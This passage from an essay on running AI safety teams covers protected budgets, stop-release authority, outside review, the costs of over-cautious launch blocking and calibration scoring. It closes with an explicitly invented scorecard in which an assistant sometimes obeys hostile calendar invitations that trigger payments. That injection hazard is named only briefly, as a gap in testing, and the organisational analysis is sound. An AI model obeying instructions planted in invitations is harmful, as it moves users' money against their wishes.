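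Voters make a similar mistake. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US disaster spending with presidential election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in future damage. Perhaps voters notice a relief cheque but never hear about preparedness. Whatever the reason, politicians have more incentive to spend on relief. A safety team inside a company can at least tell the people who set its budget what it has done.

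### Protecting the work without rewarding alarm

A protected budget is the most direct remedy. The company sets the safety team's funding for two years, and nobody responsible for a launch can move the money or borrow the staff. This prevents the second stage of the trap, because managers under pressure can no longer take time from prevention without asking. But the money may stay with old hazards after new ones become more important, so the team should be free to move it between hazards. A protected budget is easier to check when a company has one safety team than when it spreads the work among specialists, as OpenAI reportedly did with its Preparedness team.

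Someone on the safety team also needs the authority to stop a release, in practice as well as on paper. If nobody has used it in five years, the company may have had no bad launches, or the person who holds it may be afraid to use it. A drill can help show which is true, for example by giving that person a fictional launch with a serious flaw.

People outside the product line should review the team's work and decide its pay. If the head of the product sets the head of safety's bonus, the head of safety has little real power to stop a launch. Outsiders know less about the product, though, and may ask for documents that don't improve safety. The company can reduce this problem by borrowing reviewers from its other products.

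All three remedies make a safety team stronger, but a stronger team can also do harm. Suppose a month's delay costs $200,000 and a bad launch costs $5 million. If the delay would remove the danger, stopping a launch is worthwhile only when the chance of a bad launch is above 4%. A team that is blamed for every missed harm but not for delays will stop launches when the chance is only 1%. Over 100 such launches, the delays would cost $20 million and prevent, on average, one $5 million loss. Engineers would also learn to ignore the team's warnings, even the correct ones.

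A team whose budget depends on finding dangers has another reason to exaggerate them, perhaps without realizing it. Counting alarms as achievements would make this worse. Scoring the team's forecasts is a good protection. If the team gives a 60% chance to problems that happen 10% of the time, its average Brier score will be 0.34, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10% (lower is better).

When an alarm stops a launch, nobody can see whether the alarm was right. The developer can test the cancelled version in simulation and compare the results with what the team predicted. It can also include some stopped launches among the files that go to blind reviewers. If the reviewers would have gone ahead with nearly all of these launches, the team is probably too cautious.

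### A scorecard for the assistant's team

Here is a scorecard for the assistant's team at the end of its quiet year, six months before the attack through calendar invitations. All the figures are invented. The developer set the standards in January, the team supplied the results, and two reviewers from another product checked them.

| Area | Result | Standard | Reviewers' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
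| Coverage | 76 of 95 known hazards have a working test, including all 14 of the most severe | 75% overall, and all of the most severe | Met, though the reviewers found six unlisted hazards in two days |
| Test strength | For nine kinds of attack, 299 trials each with no harmful payments; for calendar invitations, 40 trials with none | 299 trials for each of the ten kinds | Missed; the assistant might still obey 7% of hostile invitations |
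| Response to early signs | Staff reviewed half of all serious warnings within 35 minutes, but one waited 31 hours over a weekend | Every serious warning within an hour | Missed |
| Calibration | Brier score of 0.06 on 40 forecasts, four of which came true | Better than the 0.09 for giving every hazard 10% | Met, but 40 forecasts are too few to be sure |
| Cost | The filter costs $232,000 a month, including false alarms, and prevents an estimated 294 losses | At least the 78 losses a month that would cover its cost | Met, but the estimate could be as low as 54 |

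The developer shouldn't combine these into a single score, because a good result for cost would then make up for a warning that nobody read all weekend. It also shouldn't let the team revise the standards in December. The number of serious incidents belongs on a separate line below the table. This year it is zero, which raises confidence in the team from 50% to only 60%.

On this evidence the team does competent work with two specific faults. The managers should pay for weekend cover and have the team run the other 259 trials with calendar invitations before the next update. If they do neither and criminals attack through invitations in June, the reviewers will already know how the failure happened. The team had listed the hazard but run too small a test, and the managers had not acted after being told in December.
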